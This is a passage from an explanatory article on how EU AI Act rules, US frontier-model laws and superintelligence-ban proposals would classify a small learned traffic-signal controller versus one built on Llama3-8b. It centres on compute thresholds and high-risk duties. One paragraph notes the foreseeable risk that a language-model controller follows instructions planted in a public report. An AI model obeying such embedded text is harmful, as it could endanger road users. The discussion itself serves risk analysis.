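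The controller would probably still be high-risk even with a conflict monitor. The Commission's draft takes into account any backup system that could prevent the harm, and the monitor does prevent conflicting green lights. But it doesn't stop a queue from blocking an ambulance, and the draft lists gridlock and obstructed emergency services among the dangers of a similar control system.

The draft also limits its coverage to traffic systems whose operator is a "critical entity", a status that national governments assign under a separate EU law. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out that the same system is not high-risk if an organisation without that status uses it. Two neighbouring cities could therefore run identical controllers, with only one classed as high-risk. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent large-scale disruption, but pedestrians face the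 same danger in both cities.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission plans to adopt a final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026.

### Advice and connected systems

A supplier can't avoid the high-risk category just by having an engineer approve each decision, because the Commission's draft classifies systems by their purpose, which human involvement doesn't change. The analytics platform, however, is outside the category because it only provides information. A system that writes a complete timing plan for an engineer to install with one click is somewhere between these two cases. TM2.0, a group of public and private traffic-management organisations, has asked the EU to distinguish more clearly between advisory tools and autonomous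 systems, according to ERTICO's *TM2.0 calls for sector specific engagement on AI Act guidelines*.

Navigation apps would mostly fall outside the category. The draft covers direct physical dangers but not damage that third parties cause, so it does little about diverted cars filling a street. A test based on purpose is poorly suited to harm that arises when millions of drivers each follow reasonable advice.

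The draft handles connected systems better. If several AI systems work together towards a high-risk purpose, the Commission treats them as one system, even if they are agents that coordinate. A city that linked its signal optimiser to a navigation app to run the lights could not avoid the rules by having the two assessed separately.

### What high-risk status requires

The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works and keep logs. The supplier must also show that the system is accurate and robust, and design it so that people can oversee it. The city must monitor the system in use and assign competent staff to oversee it. For traffic systems, the supplier normally carries out the required assessment itself. Among the systems listed in Annex III, the Act involves outside assessors only for biometric systems, such as face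 recognition.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in regulated products such as lifts. Europe's standards organisations were late with the technical standards that suppliers need in order to comply, and national governments were late setting up the authorities that will enforce the rules.

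A system already in use on the starting date is exempt until someone significantly changes its design, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the city installs its small learned controller in early 2027, it has until August 2030 to comply. Replacing the network with a language model in 2028 would very likely count as a significant change, and the duties would then apply at once. This trigger is sensible because the replacement also removes any safety that came from the old controller's limited abilities.

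### General-purpose models

The AI Act's other test applies to models rather than complete systems. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is general-purpose if it displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission explained how to apply this test in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025.

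Generality is hard to measure, so the guidelines use training compute as a rough sign of it, counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. According to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* (2025), training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly this much compute.

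A model can exceed the threshold without being general-purpose. One of the guidelines' examples is a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP only to transcribe speech. It generates language and exceeds the threshold tenfold, but it can do only a narrow set of tasks. Models that took as much computing to train but only play chess or forecast the weather aren't general-purpose either.

The maker of a general-purpose model has to document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but makers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. Its maker also has to test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

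### The same controller, built two ways

Suppose the district's small learned controller has 10,000 weights and trains on 100 million decisions. Training a network takes about six operations per weight for each example, so the total is $6 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP, about 17 billion times below the general-purpose threshold. The controller also can't generate language or do anything except choose phases.

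The supplier then replaces it with a version of Llama3-8b, the open model that DGLight starts from. Meta trained this 8-billion-parameter model on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about $7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, so even this small language model is well over the threshold.

| Requirement | Small learned policy | Controller built on Llama3-8b |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for the supplier and the city | Probably | Probably |
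| General-purpose duties for the model's maker | No | Yes |
| Systemic-risk duties for the model's maker | No | No, but likely for a leading commercial model |
| Written agreement with outside suppliers of components | Yes, except for free open-source components | Yes, even if the model is open-source |

The high-risk duties stay the same because the purpose has not changed. The new duties fall mainly on Meta. Under the 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally takes on the original maker's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens of traffic examples would take about $5 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, roughly 1/150,000 of the original compute.

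The written agreement could be the hardest part for the controller's supplier. It has to specify the information, technical access and help the supplier will get to comply. The omnibus exempts free and open-source components from this rule, unless they are general-purpose models. A company that lets anyone download its model may not want to negotiate with every firm that uses it.

A city can also become a provider by accident. If its engineers connect a general office assistant to the traffic lights, they have changed the assistant's purpose, and the city takes on a provider's duties. Under the omnibus, the assistant's original provider has to give the city documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing. It doesn't have to help if it clearly specified that its product should not be turned into a high-risk system, and the city might then be unable to meet its duties.

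A company that sells an assistant for every possible use may itself be selling a high-risk system. In the general part of its draft, the European Commission counts high-risk uses as part of a product's purpose if the company presents the product as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising suggests they are allowed.

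None of this requires the language model's output to pass through a filter that accepts only phase pairs. The supplier has to address foreseeable risks, such as a public report containing instructions that the model might follow, but it can choose how. The supplier therefore has the same basic duties under the law for both versions, even though a closed list of commands limits the language model much more than a description of its purpose does.

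### Frontier laws in the United States

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to developers who train a broadly capable model with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. Its heaviest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and explain how they follow it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses similar thresholds and allows 72 hours for incident reports.

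Neither law would cover the small controller, even if it ran every traffic light in Los Angeles. If a city built its controller on a leading commercial model, the laws would cover the model's developer, but not the city or the firm that adapted the model.

The frontier laws deliberately target huge models. SB 53 addresses catastrophes, which it defines partly as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Traffic-engineering standards and liability law cover a fatal crash at one junction. Falling outside the frontier laws shows only that a traffic system's developer didn't train a huge model, so it isn't evidence that the system is safe.

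### Proposals to restrict superintelligence

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for at least 20 years. In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, ControlAI's director describes superintelligence as AI "smarter than humans across a general range of tasks". He says the plan wouldn't stop other AI development, and he expects AI to automate most labour even without superintelligence.

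The exemption is therefore much wider than narrow AI, since it would cover many general-purpose models as well as the small controller. But the plan has other conditions, including one against "unbounded" AI, meaning systems whose capabilities developers can't establish in advance. A network that picks one of eight phase pairs would easily satisfy that condition, but a language-model agent with access to email and a command line might not.

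Miotti acknowledges that nobody can yet measure a system's intelligence or predict exactly what it will be able to do before training it. A ban therefore has to use a substitute measure, and he considers compute the best one available.

Researchers at MIRI turned this idea into specific limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their draft would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and require monitoring of those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. Developers could still train a model like Llama3-8b under supervision. Training the small controller would take less than a billionth of the compute at which monitoring begins. An international body could also make exceptions for fields it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

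### Why compute is a poor measure of breadth

Regulators favour compute because they can estimate it before training starts, and because large training runs need many specialised chips. But it doesn't measure what a model can do. The speech transcriber in the EU guidelines took more compute to train than Llama3-8b, which can do far more kinds of task.

Better methods also reduce the compute that a given ability requires. Miotti cites the Chinchilla research, which improved performance for the same compute by better balancing a model's size and its training data. Models can also do better by computing for longer when they answer, which limits on training compute don't cover. He therefore argues that policy shouldn't rely on compute thresholds alone.

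A fixed compute threshold can become outdated quickly. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model with the same abilities as one that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP to train today would take less than MIRI's limit of $10^{24}$ in about four and a half years. MIRI's draft tries to prevent this by also restricting research that would make training more efficient, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

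Regulators could instead keep lowering the threshold, but this would cover more narrow systems, and they would need another test to exempt them. Exempting whole fields, as MIRI suggests, is simple but leaves a gap. Waymo's experimental driving model builds on Gemini, so an exemption for self-driving vehicles could also cover the training of a general-purpose model. The EU avoids that gap by examining the range of tasks a model can do, but someone has to test each model.
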